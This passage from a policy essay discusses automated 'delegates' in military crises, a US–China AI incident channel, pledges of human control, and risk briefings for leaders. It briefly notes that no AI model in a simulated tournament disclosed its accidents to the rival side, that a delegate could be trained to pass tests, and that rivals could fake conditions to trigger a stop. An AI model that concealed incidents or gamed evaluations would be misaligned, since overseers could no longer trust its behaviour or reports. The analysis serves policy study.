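Disclosure is risky, because a rival that knows exactly what makes a delegate stop can fake those conditions. It could jam a few sensors and imitate a runaway, freezing the other side's ships while its own moved. A language model's instructions are also a poor guide to its behaviour, as the inconsistent answers in the simulated crises showed. The two governments would learn more by running both delegates through the same mock crises, with observers from each side, than by reading their orders. But a government could train its delegate to do well in the tests, and might not want the rival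 to study it so closely.

### A channel for declaring accidents

A direct channel raises the actual catch rate by helping with the last stage of a stop, when the rival has to understand what happened and hold back too. If each of the five stages works 90% of the time, the whole stop works 59% of the time. A channel that raised the last stage to 99% would increase this only to 65%.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The new agreement would create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and he thinks it could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents.

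After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being established, and he hoped the two countries would also exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

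The incidents experts have in mind are mostly civilian. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo cites an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Triolo thinks both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A channel with staff and practice could carry a message about a drone that fired by mistake, but the armed forces would have to report such mistakes to it, and nothing published so far indicates that they will.

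A government might not use the channel even if it existed. No model in Payne's tournament told its rival about an accident, and a human government might also keep quiet because an unexplained escalation looks like resolve. The other side may also not answer, as when Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A message that does arrive may be a lie. Suppose accidental and deliberate attacks are equally likely, and a government that attacked on purpose would claim an accident half the time. If every government that had an accident admitted it, the claim would raise the probability of an accident only from 50% to 67%. The sender would have to support the claim with an action that would hurt an attacker more than it would hurt an honest government, such as pulling back the unit involved.

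### What governments have promised

Most official statements on AI and nuclear weapons are about who may start a nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States promised human control in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and not let them initiate nuclear use.

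The newest understanding is broader but vaguer. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described their agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He also said that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

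A delegate that halted a fleet on its own authority would break the first of these rules, because halting is a military decision, but comply with the second, because halting launches nothing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks, so no official text can show which version Trump and Xi meant. The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

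Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises, but the declaration contains neither.

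No government appears to have publicly committed to adopting or forbidding automated stopping. The promised nuclear dialogue would be one place to raise the issue. Negotiators would need worked examples of how a crisis escalates out of control before they could agree on what should trigger a stop. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

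### Showing leaders the raw risk

A government can change its own leader's briefings without the rival's cooperation. A briefing that gives only the net risk doesn't show how much the leader is relying on the delegate.

Suppose a leader has to choose between a patrol and a convoy. The patrol has a raw risk of 1%, which the delegate can't reduce. The convoy has a raw risk of 10%, but the delegate is supposed to catch 90% of runaways. Both options have a net risk of 1%, so they look the same in a briefing that gives only net risk. If the delegate catches only half of runaways, the patrol's risk is still 1%, but the convoy's is 5%. A briefing that gave both raw and net risk, along with the result if the delegate does worse than expected, would show the leader this difference.

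This acts on the leader's belief about the catch rate, or at least makes the leader notice that it is a belief. A stricter version would cap the raw risk of each step. With a 2% cap, the real risk of a step stays at or below 1% as long as the delegate catches at least half of runaways, however much the leader trusts it.

The raw figure is the weak point because nobody has good data on how often a convoy leads to war. Officials who want the operation approved can understate the risk, and a precise-looking number may reassure a leader more than it should. A range from analysts with no stake in the operation or the software would be better. Wording matters too, as the West Point cadets' response to descriptions of testing showed. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by adding a group of players who see both figures to the experiment on safeguards proposed earlier.

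A leader who keeps to a ceiling will sometimes back down when a bolder rival does not. A rival that learns the ceiling knows how far to push, so the leader has a reason to keep it private. Keeping it secret is less dangerous than hiding a delegate, because the leader turns down the convoy instead of sending forces that then halt without explanation in the middle of a crisis.
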